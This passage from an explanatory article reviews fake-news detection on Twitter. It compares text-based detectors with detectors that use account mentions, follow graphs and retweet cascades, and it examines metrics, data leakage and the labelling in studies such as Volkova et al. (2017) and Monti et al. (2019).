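# Detecting fake news from text and account interactions on Twitter

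## What text and account interactions each tell a detector

Fake-news detection uses machine learning to estimate whether a news article or social-media post is false, misleading or from an unreliable source. Most detectors take only the words as input. Others also use account interactions: whom the post mentions, who retweeted it, who follows whom and what else the same people have shared. Much of the research uses Twitter (now X), where these interactions are mostly public and where, for years, researchers could download them in bulk. How much the interactions help depends heavily on how a study encodes them and how it separates its training data from its test data.

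### Four types with the same wording

"Fake news" covers material written for different purposes. Propagandists try to move an audience towards a political or social agenda. *False News On Social Media* (2019) describes their messages as deceptive, one-sided and selective in what they leave out, so a propaganda article can consist largely of true sentences. A hoax is an invented story meant to be taken as fact, such as a false report of a celebrity's death. Satire is also invented, but *Truth of Varying Shades*, by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, points out that it cues the reader not to take it seriously. Click-bait uses an eye-catching headline to attract traffic and advertising money. *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021) counts it among the least severe types because its main fault is that the headline doesn't match the article.

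Posts with identical wording can differ in their author's aim and in the page they link to. An invented example is "City council bans barbecues from Monday. Read this before they take it down." A comedy site could publish it as a joke, and a hoaxer could publish it hoping that people believe it. A party's outlet could base it on a real but minor rule to make the council look tyrannical. A site that lives on advertising could use it to link to an article explaining that one park will close its grills for two days.

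One item can also belong to several types, as *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) stresses. Satire, for example, works like a hoax when people share it without the context that shows it is a joke.

Nobody can judge intent from a single post, so researchers often label whole sources, counting everything from a site on a list of propaganda outlets as propaganda. This saves a lot of work, but a detector can then score perfectly by recognising the source, even if it has learned nothing about truth or intent.

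### Why text can fail and accounts might help

Text detectors rely on publishers' habits of style and topic. Rashkin and colleagues trained a classifier on words and short phrases from four sources, one each for satire, hoaxes, propaganda and trusted news. It reached an F1 score (explained below; the maximum is 1) of 0.91 on new articles from the same sources. On articles from other sources it scored 0.65, still far above the 0.26 expected from random guessing.

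Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found a more extreme case in a popular dataset that pairs articles from a single newswire with articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Models trained on it score above 0.98, but when Verma tested three of them on a separate set of short political claims, they ranked true against false barely better than chance. The difference in genre between full articles and one-line claims must explain some of the drop, but a model that had learned to separate true from false well enough to be useful should have done better.

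Style is also easy to change. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) used a language model to rewrite fake articles in the style of a mainstream outlet and real ones in the style of a tabloid, which cut the F1 of text-based detectors by up to 38 points. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) ran the same kind of attack on three small open-weight language models that had no special training for the task. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 37% on one dataset, while the models' confidence stayed about the same.

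Account data is useful because rewriting an article does not change who has shared it. People tend to connect with others like themselves and behave as they do, which sociologists call homophily. They also go back to the same sources. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, took accounts with at least three shares in two Twitter datasets, PolitiFact (political news) and GossipCop (celebrity news), and computed what fraction of each account's shares went to fake stories. The fractions clustered near 0 and near 1. If nine of an account's ten shares have been fake stories, its next share is some evidence that the new story is fake, even before anyone reads it, and evidence from many such accounts adds up. However, a true story will look false if it appeals mainly to accounts that usually share fake ones.

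In *Information Credibility on Twitter*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) collected bursts of tweets about news topics, paid raters to judge how believable each topic was, and wrote dozens of features by hand, from question marks to follower counts to the depth of the retweet tree. A decision tree using all the features matched the raters' judgments 86% of the time. Trees using only the text, author or propagation features reached 74%, 73% and 76%, so no single kind of evidence accounted for all of the accuracy. These figures measure agreement with what raters believed, not with what was true. In *Some Like it Hoax*, Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues (2017) classified Facebook posts without using their text. They took 15,500 posts and the 909,236 users who had liked them, learned one weight per user, and classified each post by adding up the weights of its likers. Accuracy exceeded 99%.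 However, they counted every post from a conspiracy page as a hoax and every post from a science page as reliable, so the figure mostly reflects how little the two audiences overlapped. Among users with at least two likes, 95% had liked only one kind of page.

### Four ways to encode interactions

Suppose Ana writes the barbecue post and mentions Eve, a radio host. Ben and Cleo retweet it, and Dan retweets it after seeing it through Ben. Ben and Cleo follow Ana and each other. Dan follows Ben. Eve follows none of them and never reacts. Some weeks earlier, Ben and Dan both shared an article that fact-checkers rated false, and Cleo shared one that they rated true.

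An account graph can hold all of this information, though no common encoding preserves all of it. The graph is a network in which the points are accounts, and sometimes posts or articles, and the links are interactions.

| Encoding | What the barbecue post becomes | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of mentioned accounts | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), with one place per account from Ana to Eve | Whom the post names | Everyone who shared it, and all links between accounts |
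| Cascade | Ana → Ben → Dan and Ana → Cleo | Who passed the post on, from whom and in what order | Eve, the follow tie between Ben and Cleo, everyone's earlier shares |
| Follow graph | Five follow links among Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan | Standing ties among the people who shared it | The order of sharing, and all other articles |
| Sharing graph | Four accounts linked to the post, two of them also to the false article and one to the true article | Overlaps in what people share | Who follows whom, and who shared first |

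The vector is the crudest of these representations and the easiest to feed into a neural network. *Separating Facts from Fiction* (Volkova, Shaffer and colleagues, 2017) used a vector of mentions, alongside words, as input to its network. In practice, such a vector has an entry for every account in the training data, so nearly all its entries are zero, and it cannot represent accounts that appear later. Tacchini and colleagues used the same kind of vector, with likes instead of mentions.

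A cascade is the tree formed by one original post and all its retweets, so it describes the spread of a single item. A sharing graph links each account to the articles or posts it has shared, and is useful only when it covers many items.

Kim and colleagues compress the sharing graph further. They write it as a table $E$ with a row for each account and a column for each article, where each entry counts how often that account shared that article, and then compute

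$$A = E^{\top}E .$$

Each off-diagonal entry of $A$ measures how much the audiences of two articles overlap. The barbecue post has a link of weight 2 to the false article, through Ben and Dan, and a link of weight 1 to the true article, through Cleo. No account shared both the false and the true article, so their link has weight 0. The post is therefore tied more closely to the false article than to the true one. $A$ doesn't record which accounts produced a link, so any other two accounts with the same shares as Ben and Dan would have given the same weight of 2.

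### Account identity and graph structure

In this field's papers, adding "the social graph" can mean adding either of two signals. The account identity signal is the information a detector gets from knowing which accounts interact with a post, regardless of how those accounts are linked. The graph structure signal is the information it gets from the pattern of links alone.

If Ben and Dan were replaced with two people who had only ever shared true stories, and every link around the barbecue post were kept, the identity signal would change completely but the structure signal would stay the same. If Ben and Dan remained but Dan followed Cleo instead of Ben, the structure signal would change because the same people would be connected differently.

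A vector of mentioned accounts contains only identity, while a cascade without names contains only structure. Follow graphs and sharing graphs usually contain both, and claims about them tend to be vague about which one helps. If adding a follow graph to a text model raises the score, the increase alone doesn't show whether identity or structure was responsible.

Some studies build identity and structure features separately. Zhou and Zafarani (2019), in *Network-based Fake News Detection*, give each account a "susceptibility", which is the fraction of the stories it has spread that are fake. This is an identity feature because it describes the account's record. They also measure the distance in the friendship network between a story's two most remote spreaders, and how densely its spreaders are connected. These are structure features because they don't depend on who the spreaders are or what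 they have done before.

### One round of neighbour averaging

Most recent detectors that use an account graph process it with a graph neural network (GNN), a model that describes each point by repeatedly combining its own features with those of its neighbours. In its simplest form, one round replaces the number $h_v$ attached to a point $v$ by the average over that point and its neighbours $N(v)$:

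$$h_v' = \frac{1}{1+|N(v)|}\Big(h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big).$$

Each account starts with the number of false articles it shared before the barbecue post, which is 1 for Ben and Dan and 0 for Ana and Cleo. A follow in either direction counts as a link. Each round replaces an account's number with the average of its own number and its neighbours'. Ana's neighbours are Ben and Cleo, so her new number is (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33. Ben's neighbours are Ana, Cleo and Dan, so his is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.50. Cleo gets 0.33, and Dan, whose only neighbour is Ben, stays at 1. Ana had shared no false articles, so her 0.33 comes entirely from Ben's record. A second round would raise her number to 0.39, which includes a small contribution from Dan's record through Ben.

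To classify the post, a detector can average the four accounts' numbers after the first round, which gives 0.54. If Dan followed Cleo instead of Ben, the average would be 0.42, even with the same accounts and histories. A plain average of the starting numbers is 0.50 in both cases. So a GNN's output can depend on who follows whom as well as on who shared the post, which isn't possible for a detector given only a list of sharers. This example doesn't show whether that helps classify real posts.

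Working models attach hundreds of numbers to each point, often as a summary of text. After each averaging step, they multiply the result by learned weights and apply a non-linear function. *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks*, a 2023 survey by Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, reports that more than half of the methods it covers use graph convolutional networks, which are close to the averaging above. Another common choice is the graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

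### Accuracy, F1 and ROC AUC

Accuracy is the share of posts that a detector labels correctly, and it makes a detector look better than it is when one class is much larger than the others. Suppose a test set has 90 propaganda posts and 10 click-bait posts. A detector that labels every post propaganda has an accuracy of 90%. A detector that catches 6 of the 10 click-bait posts but mislabels 6 propaganda posts as click-bait also has an accuracy of 90%.

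F1 separates the two. Precision is the share of a detector's click-bait verdicts that are right, recall is the share of the real click-bait that it catches, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

The detector that finds some click-bait has a precision of 6/12 and a recall of 6/10 on that class, giving an F1 of 0.55. Its F1 on propaganda is 0.94. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. This detector's macro F1 is 0.74. The detector that calls everything propaganda scores 0.95 on propaganda and 0 on click-bait, for a macro F1 of 0.47. Micro F1 pools all the decisions before computing the score. When every post gets exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, and both detectors score 0.90.

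ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when a detector gives each post a score instead of a verdict. It equals the chance that a random click-bait post gets a higher score than a random post of another type. If two click-bait posts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three other posts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the click-bait post scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The measure does not depend on how rare click-bait is, so a detector with a high ROC AUC can still raise many false alarms.

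### Leakage

All these scores are reliable only if the test posts are new to the detector. Leakage is information shared between training and test data that makes a model look better than it would be on new cases, and account data can cause it in several ways.

When Tacchini and colleagues split their Facebook posts at random, the same pages and fans appeared in both the training and test sets. They then held out one whole page at a time, and the model with one weight per user averaged 79% accuracy. With half of the pages held out, it averaged 72%. A second method stayed at 99% in both tests. It passes scores from known posts to the users who liked them, and from those users to other posts they liked, and so on, so a user who never liked a training post can still get a score. The links between accounts and posts clearly helped a lot there, but the method needed to see the likes on the test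 posts, and the labels still came from the pages.

*Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection* (Karnam, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) grouped Reddit test posts by the share of participating accounts that had appeared in training. When more than half had appeared, three GNNs with account histories reached 93% accuracy, compared with 83–86% for versions with only text features. When none had appeared, the models with histories fell to 63–69% and the text-only versions to 66–69%. The posts in that last group were evidently harder for all the models, but the advantage from account histories had also disappeared. Using familiar accounts is legitimate because a detector in daily use would encounter many of them again, but the 93% figure does not predict accuracy on posts where all the accounts are new.

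Stories can also leak from the training set into the test set, since hundreds of tweets may carry the same headline and a random split of tweets puts copies in both. In the newswire collection that Verma audited, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the duplicates and two other clues (a topic field and the news agency's name) lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981, because the publishers' style was enough to tell the classes apart. Removing duplicates is therefore weak protection against leakage if the same publishers remain in both sets.

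Graph methods are most prone to leakage from the future. A random split lets a model train on December's stories and be tested on June's, and a graph built from the whole dataset includes shares made after the prediction. Kim and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of articles, tested on the latest 20%, and built a separate graph for each period from that period's shares alone. With this setup, the F1 of existing graph-based detectors dropped by up to 8.6 points. The best of them still beat the best text-only model, by 3 points on PolitiFact and about 14 on GossipCop.

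## Separating propaganda, satire, hoaxes and click-bait by words and mentions

In a 2017 study, Volkova and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trained neural networks to separate posts by verified news outlets from "suspicious news", meaning posts from accounts listed as propaganda, satire, hoax or click-bait. They also trained networks to tell those four types apart. They tested the networks with and without a vector of mentioned accounts to measure what mentions add to words. Mentions improved classification of the four types more than anything else they tried. However, one type makes up most of the data and two of the others come from fewer than ten accounts each, so mentions may have helped the networks recognise a post's source rather than its type.

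### Two weeks of retweets

The posts come from the Twitter firehose, the full stream of public tweets, for 15 to 29 March 2016, a period that includes the Brussels bombings of 22 March. Volkova and colleagues started from lists of news accounts and collected retweets, by any user, that mentioned one of them. They gave each retweet the label of the listed account it mentioned. After they removed duplicates, about 130,000 posts remained.

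| Class | Accounts | Posts | Posts per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 99 | 56,721 | 572 |
| Satire | 9 | 3,156 | 351 |
| Hoax | 8 | 4,549 | 569 |
| Click-bait | 18 | 1,366 | 76 |
| Verified | 166 | 65,792 | 396 |

The four suspicious classes total 65,792 posts, the same as the number of verified posts, so the authors presumably sampled one side to match the other. Random guessing on the first task would therefore be right half the time. In the second task, however, 86% of the suspicious posts are propaganda and only 2% are click-bait.

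The study started with 174 suspicious and 252 verified accounts, but the table includes only 134 and 166. The paper gives no reason for the difference, but the missing accounts may have had no usable retweets in those two weeks.

Keeping to a short period around one event made the posts more alike in length and style, as the researchers intended, but they never tested the networks on another month's news. Topics differed between the types even within the fortnight. The most retweeted propaganda was largely about the bombings, while hoaxes and click-bait covered a wide mix of other subjects. That difference could help a network classify posts from March 2016 but be useless for posts from April.

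### The dispute over the propaganda list

The satire, hoax and click-bait labels came from a public website that listed fake-news sources. The propaganda labels came from PropOrNot, an anonymous group that in late 2016 published a list of more than 200 websites. PropOrNot's *An Initial Set of Sites That Reliably Echo Russian Propaganda* (2016) describes manual and automated analysis of each outlet's content, timing and technical traces. The Washington Post reported the group's findings on 24 November 2016, and critics attacked the list within days.

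Writers for The Intercept (2016) objected that PropOrNot named none of its members and did not explain its criteria in detail. They accepted that RT and Sputnik, which the Russian government funds, publish Russian propaganda, but criticized the list for putting independent outlets such as Truthdig, Naked Capitalism and Antiwar.com in the same category. Beaujon's *Washington Post Appends Editor’s Note to Russian Propaganda Story* relays a similar criticism from Adrian Chen of the New Yorker, who found the group's methods messy and its work nearly impossible to verify. On 7 December the Post added a note to its article saying that it did not vouch for PropOrNot's findings about any individual outlet. David Uberti of the Columbia Journalism Review argued in *Washington Post fake news story blurs the definition of fake news* (2016) that the note was not enough, because the article had repeated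 the group's claims as fact.

PropOrNot replied that an outlet had to meet all its criteria consistently over time, and that it would remove any that did not. It removed five sites after talking to their operators. But it also offered to remove any outlet whose operators came to share its view of Putin's government and decided to do something about it. That is an odd rule for a list based on what outlets have published, because a change in the operators' views doesn't change their past articles.

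Even if the list is trustworthy, it may not suit this study, because Volkova and colleagues distinguish their types by intent and PropOrNot explicitly declined to judge intent. The group wrote that it usually could not know people's motives, and it treated paid agents, sincere believers and opportunists alike if their outlets kept repeating Russian state media. The propaganda class is therefore closer to a set of outlets that one group thought were echoing Moscow in 2016 than to propaganda as the study defines it.

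Volkova and colleagues checked the list by hand, confirming that each account and its website showed at least one of four signs: trying to persuade, influencing emotions or opinions, targeting audiences for political, ideological or religious purposes, and sending one-sided or selective messages. The opinion pages of most newspapers would qualify, because they try to persuade. The check evidently left disputed outlets on the list, since the paper's diagram of mentions between accounts includes Antiwar.com, Consortium News and WikiLeaks.

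### Labelling accounts instead of posts

Volkova and colleagues concede in a footnote that they should have labelled tweets rather than accounts, but say this would have been extremely costly and slow.

Golbeck and colleagues built a dataset of fake and satirical stories about American politics. They verified the stories by hand and paired each fake one with an article from a reliable source that rebuts it. As *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019) describes, the labels depend on a story's content and the stories come from many sources, so recognising a source should help a detector much less. But verifying stories by hand takes a lot of work, and the dataset has only 283 fake stories and 203 satirical ones, compared with 65,792 suspicious posts in the Brussels data.

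Volkova's group later presented account-level labels as an advantage. Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2019) write in *Multilingual Multimodal Digital Deception Detection and Spread across Social Platforms* that they label sources to capture the intent behind deceptive content. This is reasonable for a site that publishes only invented stories. It works less well for an outlet that mixes true and false reports, and hardly at all when the people who made the list said they did not know the sources' intent.

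### One post through the network

Suppose Ana's account is on the click-bait list, and Ben retweets her barbecue post, which mentions Eve. The retweet includes Ana's account name because Ben is retweeting her, and Eve's because it was in the original post. Its label is click-bait because Ana is on that list.

The network handles the words and the mentions separately at first. On the word side, it replaces each word with an embedding, a list of 200 numbers that is similar for words that people use in similar ways. The embeddings start from GloVe, a public set that its makers had already trained on a large amount of text. The authors then tried two ways of combining the words:

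- A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a type of recurrent network, reads the words in order and updates a running summary of 100 numbers. By the time it reaches "barbecues", the summary already reflects "city council bans".
- A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the sentence and keeps each filter's strongest response. A filter that responds to "before they take it down" will do so wherever the phrase occurs.

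On the mention side, the input is the vector of mentioned accounts. The authors took out the source account, since the label came from it and the network could otherwise have read off the answer. With Ana removed, the barbecue post's vector has a single 1, for Eve. The first layer multiplies this vector $m$ by a matrix of learned weights $W$. Because $m$ contains only zeros and ones, the product is a sum of columns:

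$$W m = \sum_{a \in M} w_a ,$$

where $M$ is the set of accounts that the post still mentions and $w_a$ is the column for account $a$. For this post the sum is just $w_{\text{Eve}}$. So the network learns one list of numbers for each account that posts mention, and that list, a pure account identity signal, is all it has to go on about Eve.

The network then combines the text and the interactions by late fusion, which means encoding them separately and joining the results shortly before classification. It puts the two summaries side by side and passes them through another layer of 100 units. That layer can learn combinations, for instance that a mention of Eve matters only when the wording resembles a headline. The network outputs a single probability for the first task and four probabilities that add up to 1 for the second. If it gives the barbecue post 0.55 for propaganda and 0.30 for click-bait,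 the correct label, training adjusts all the weights, including $w_{\text{Eve}}$, to make click-bait more likely.

If a post mentions nobody except its source, its mention vector is all zeros and the network can only use the words. The authors don't report how often this happened, so a small average gain from mentions could come from a strong signal in a few posts or a weak one in many.

They also added linguistic cues, using the same late fusion. These are counts of words such as hedges ("possibly"), subjective words and morally charged words, along with the categories of LIWC, a dictionary widely used in psychology. They tested every version with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

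### What mentions and cues added

These are the results for the recurrent network. The last row is a baseline, calculated from the class sizes, for a detector that always gives the same answer (propaganda, on the second task).

| Input | Suspicious or verified: accuracy | Four types: micro F1 | Four types: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Words and mentions | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
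| Words and cues | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Words, mentions and cues | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Same answer every time | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.23 |

Cues helped far more than mentions on the first task. On the task of separating propaganda, satire, hoaxes and click-bait, however, mentions raised macro F1 by 0.08, while cues added nothing. Adding cues to mentions lowered macro F1 from 0.71 to 0.66. The convolutional network followed the same pattern, with a macro F1 of 0.63 from words, 0.70 with mentions and 0.61 with cues. Adding features that describe grammar made the recurrent network slightly worse on both tasks.

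Cues may have failed on the second task because propaganda, hoaxes and click-bait used the cue words at similar rates. Satire stood out, with 15.2% of satirical tweets containing an implicative verb (one like "manage" or "fail", which implies whether something happened), compared with 8.6% of propaganda tweets. But satire makes up only 5% of the suspicious posts.

The jump from 0.78 to 0.93 on the first task is harder to explain. The cues are counts of words that the network has already read, and their published rates barely differ between the two classes. For example, 32.8% of suspicious tweets and 28.8% of verified ones contained a subjective word. A rule that called tweets with such a word suspicious and the rest verified would be right 52% of the time. Many weak cues can add up, and LIWC has many categories besides those with published rates, but the same cues improved logistic regression,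 a much simpler classifier, by only 0.03 or 0.04. The authors don't discuss why a neural network gained about 0.15.

Mentions helped more consistently, improving all four models that Volkova and colleagues tested, on both tasks. On the four types, the macro F1 of logistic regression rose from 0.40 to 0.57 when its text input was a 200-number summary of each tweet, and from 0.48 to 0.59 when the input was weighted word counts. The neural networks started at 0.63 and gained 0.07 or 0.08. The higher a model scored without mentions, the less it gained from them, which suggests that text and mentions carry some of the same information. The language models of 2026 are much better at processing text than an LSTM from 2017, so mentions might add less to them.

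### Comparing the scores with a constant guess

The paper gives the gain from mentions on the four types as 0.02 F1, which matches the change in micro F1, from 0.90 to 0.92. The gain in macro F1 was four times as large because of the size of the propaganda class.

Of the 65,792 suspicious posts, 56,721 are propaganda, so a detector that labels every post as propaganda has a micro F1 of 0.86. Its F1 is 0.93 on propaganda and 0 on each of the other three types, so its macro F1 is 0.23.

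A micro F1 of 0.90 looks much less impressive when a constant guess scores 0.86. Both versions of logistic regression that used only text scored below the constant guess, at 0.82 and 0.84. They still had some value, since their macro F1 was around twice the constant guess's 0.23. They found some of the rare posts but mislabelled a lot of propaganda in the process.

Adding mentions cut the recurrent network's error rate from 10% to 8%, which is roughly 1,300 fewer misclassified posts. Macro F1 shows that the improvement was mostly in the rare types. If the network's F1 on propaganda was about 0.95 both times, its average over satire, hoaxes and click-bait rose from about 0.52 to 0.63. That would be a useful gain, but it may not have been spread evenly, and the authors don't give scores for each type. An increase of 0.32 in one type's F1 would raise the macro average by 0.08 even if the other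 three stayed the same. Much of the gain could have come from click-bait, which had only 1,366 posts from 18 accounts.

Later papers cite very different scores for this experiment. Glenski and colleagues cite a multi-class F1 of 0.91, the micro score with all the inputs. Ghanem, Rosso and Rangel (2019), in *An Emotional Analysis of False Information in Social Media and News Articles*, cite 71%, the macro score with words and mentions. Someone who saw only the first figure might think that separating the four types was nearly a solved problem in 2017.

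### Do mentions reveal the type or the source?

Each of the nine satire accounts contributed about 351 posts. Volkova and colleagues don't say whether they kept each account's posts together when they divided the data into ten parts. If they split the posts at random, there would be leakage, because about 316 posts from a typical satire account would be in the training data while the other 35 were in the test data.

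Removing the source's own name from the mention vector only partly solves this, because outlets repeatedly mention the same accounts, such as those of their columnists, sister publications and podcast hosts. If a satire site credits its cartoonist in half of its posts, the network will learn that a mention of the cartoonist means satire. This will be right for every such post in the test, but it won't help with another satire site, which has a different cartoonist. Words can also reveal the source, through a slogan or a house style, so splitting the data by account would probably lower the text-only score as well. The mention score would probably fall further, because many handles are tied to one outlet and most words aren't.

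Mentions may also carry information about the type of post. Posts that attack a politician tend to name the politician, and a celebrity hoax may name the celebrity, whichever site publishes them. If the network relied mainly on mentions like these, its gain would carry over to new accounts. The published scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The diagram of mentions between the listed accounts is also inconclusive. Some verified accounts are connected to propaganda and click-bait accounts, but no links join hoax or satire accounts to the rest. Hoax and satire accounts may talk mostly among themselves, a pattern that a mention vector would capture. But the list has only eight hoax accounts and nine satire accounts, so the missing links could easily be due to chance in which sites were listed.

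The links in the diagram may not have been available to the network. The authors write that they excluded "source @mentions", which could mean mentions of the post's own source or of any account on their lists. If they excluded every listed account, the vectors contained none of the links in the diagram. If they excluded only the post's own source, a retweet from a small outlet could still contain a mention of RT. Using that mention to identify propaganda would be partly circular, because one of PropOrNot's reasons for listing an outlet was that it sent its readers to Russian state media.

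The distinction between type and source matters in practice because a detector is useful only for accounts that nobody has listed yet. Every post in this dataset names a listed account, so anyone can find its label by looking up the account. The experiment therefore does not show how well mentions work on unlisted accounts.

Ghanem, Ponzetto and Rosso (2019), in *FacTweet*, did split their data by account, so the test accounts were absent from the training data, but they used only text. They reused the 2017 list, left out satire because it isn't meant to mislead, and added trusted news accounts. This gave them 96 propaganda, 36 click-bait, 7 hoax and 32 trusted accounts, with about 3,000 tweets from each. Their best model, which processed tweets in groups of 20, had a macro F1 of 0.565 and an accuracy of 0.74. Labeling every account propaganda would score 0.18 and 0.56. Logistic regression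 on single tweets had a macro F1 of 0.39.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2017 ones, because the classes differ and the model classifies whole accounts. But classifying an account from thousands of tweets should be easier than classifying one from a single retweet, and the model still scored lower than the 0.63 that the 2017 network got from words, as one would expect if familiar sources had helped that network. *FacTweet* doesn't settle the question about mentions, since its features include how many accounts a tweet mentions but not which ones. Its results for hoaxes are also based on only one or two accounts per test set, because seven hoax accounts were divided among five sets.

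### Later work on the same types

Ghanem, Rosso and Rangel wanted to run their emotional analysis on the original tweets, but Twitter's terms allowed Volkova's group to share only the tweet IDs. By the time Ghanem's team tried to download the tweets, many were no longer available. The team instead collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each listed account and added real news as a fifth class.

The new collection was much more balanced because it no longer depended on how often people retweeted each account. Propaganda fell to 44% of the tweets, and click-bait rose to 36,103 tweets, from 1,366 in the Brussels data. An LSTM using only the words had a macro F1 of 0.55. Adding counts of emotional words from five dictionaries raised that to 0.60, although a simpler classifier using plain word counts reached 0.57. The team attributed part of the difficulty to abbreviations, slang and typing errors.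 Their ready-made word embeddings covered 94% of the vocabulary in news articles but only about 70% in tweets. They did not use mentions, so their study shows how hard the types are to separate by text alone but can't confirm the gain from mentions found in 2017.

Volkova's own group returned to account interactions in a multilingual study by Glenski, Ayton and colleagues, which used 7 million Twitter posts from 2016, 47% in Russian and 36% in English. They dropped satire and added conspiracy sites, then included disinformation as a fifth class in a second version of the task. Their best model had a macro F1 of 0.76 on both versions. It processed the text letter by letter and took its account information from DeepWalk, a method that makes random walks through a graph and gives similar numbers to accounts that appear on similar walks.

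Unlike the 2017 vector, DeepWalk uses the links between accounts, so the numbers representing an account depend on the accounts around it. The score of 0.76 is for text and graph together, so it doesn't show how much the graph added, or whether any gain came from the accounts' identities or the structure of their links. It also isn't evidence of improvement over the 0.71 from 2017, because the languages, classes and posts all differ.

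Two other studies by the group looked at the audiences of these sources. Glenski, Weninger and Volkova (2018), in *Propagation from Deceptive News Sources*, collected about 11 million tweets that retweeted or mentioned 282 sources between January 2016 and January 2017. They took most of the source labels from the 2017 lists. One account, that of the news site TheBlaze, was responsible for 43% of the click-bait tweets. A detector trained on such a collection could classify almost half of the click-bait tweets correctly by learning to recognise that one outlet.

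They also measured how much the audiences overlap. Of the accounts that retweeted click-bait sources, 39% had also retweeted propaganda sources, while only 3% of those that retweeted propaganda had retweeted click-bait. The authors conclude that people who share click-bait are likely to share propaganda but not the other way around. Most of that asymmetry comes from the difference in audience size. About 19,000 accounts retweeted click-bait and 234,000 retweeted propaganda, so the roughly 7,500 accounts that retweeted both are a much larger share of the click-bait group.

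A fairer comparison is with all the retweeting accounts in the collection, 13% of which had retweeted propaganda. Click-bait sharers were three times as likely to have done so. Because many people who share click-bait also share propaganda, account identity is less useful for telling the two apart. It could still help separate both from trusted news, but not cleanly, since 68% of click-bait sharers had also retweeted a trusted source.

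In the other study, *Identifying and Understanding User Reactions to Deceptive and Trusted Social News Sources* (2018), the same three authors examined how people respond to these sources. They trained a network to sort replies into categories such as question, appreciation and elaboration, and applied it to 10.8 million tweets and 6.2 million Reddit comments. The network resembles the 2017 one in that it processes words and LIWC cues separately before combining them through late fusion.

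On Twitter, deceptive sources as a group drew more appreciation and less elaboration than trusted sources. With disinformation sources excluded, the remaining deceptive sources drew less appreciation, more elaboration and more questions than trusted ones. Disinformation makes up 82% of the tweets in the deceptive group, so the pooled result mostly describes that class, much as the micro F1 from 2017 mostly describes propaganda. A detector that learned from the pooled data to treat appreciation as a sign of deception would apply the wrong rule to click-bait, conspiracy and propaganda sources.

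Reactions might still be useful to a detector that treated the types separately, but the researchers did not build one. On Reddit the differences between trusted and deceptive sources were much smaller. The network learned its categories from hand-labelled Reddit comments, so some of the contrast on Twitter may come from applying it to a different kind of writing.

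## Learning from follow ties and retweet paths

The 2017 mention vector leaves out follow ties and retweet paths. Monti, Frasca and colleagues trained a GNN on both in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (2019). According to *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (2021), their detector was the first to encode the spread of news with a graph convolutional network. All five authors worked at Fabula AI, a London start-up that Twitter bought in June 2019.

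The detector reached a ROC AUC of 0.927 with all the tweets that linked to a story, and 0.883 with a single cascade. Account profiles and network information contributed most. But the experiments don't separate the effect of the connections between accounts from the effect of the kind of accounts involved, and the same accounts could appear in both the training and the test data.

### Labels for stories instead of sources

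Volkova and colleagues labelled posts by source, so an accurate report from a listed outlet counted as propaganda, whereas Monti and colleagues labelled each story separately. Monti and colleagues took claims rated by fact-checking organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact and dropped those with mixed verdicts. They then collected the web pages the fact-checkers had referred to and kept those that someone had linked to on Twitter. Trained annotators decided whether each page repeated the claim, denied it or was about something else. If fact-checkers had rated the barbecue ban false, an article announcing the ban would be labelled false and one denying it true. With these labels, recognising an outlet helps a detector only if most of the outlet's stories fall in one class.

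This produced 1,084 claims and 1,129 pages. Nearly every claim had only one page, so a page and its claim count as the same story in this dataset. Users shared the stories in 158,951 cascades between May 2013 and January 2018, an average of 141 per story. The cascades involved 202,375 accounts with 2,443,996 follow links among them.

About 83% of the stories were true, which is surprising because fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful claims. This may be because a page that debunks a false claim is labelled true. If many of the true stories were rebuttals, the detector was partly learning to distinguish people who share a false story from people who share the correction, which is a different task from distinguishing false stories from ordinary news. The paper doesn't give the number of rebuttals.

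Each cascade takes the label of its story, even if the first tweet links to a false article to mock it. The paper reports that this label fitted most cascades.

### Two rules for inferring retweet paths

Twitter's data attribute every retweet to the original post. The barbecue cascade would arrive as three links from Ana, to Ben, Cleo and Dan, with no sign that Dan saw the post through Ben. Monti and colleagues inferred the paths with two rules from a 2018 study of Twitter rumours by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral:

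1. If the retweeter follows anyone who has already posted or retweeted the item, the retweet came from the most recent of those people.
2. If the retweeter follows none of them, it came from the one with the most followers.

Suppose Ben, Cleo and Dan retweet Ana's post at 9:10, 9:20 and 9:30. The first rule correctly links Ben to Ana and Dan to Ben. Cleo retweeted from Ana, but the rule links her to Ben because she follows both and Ben's retweet is more recent. If Finn, who follows none of them, then finds Ana's post through a search and retweets it, the second rule links him to whichever of the four has the most followers.

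Nobody can check how often such mistakes happen, because no public data record the true paths. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, tested how much the choice of rule matters. They took 28,062 cascades from the 2018 rumour data, all with at least three tweets, and drew new paths at random. The probability that account $i$ retweeted from account $j$ was

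$$p_{ij} = \gamma\, p^{F}_{ij} + (1-\gamma)\, p^{T}_{ij},$$

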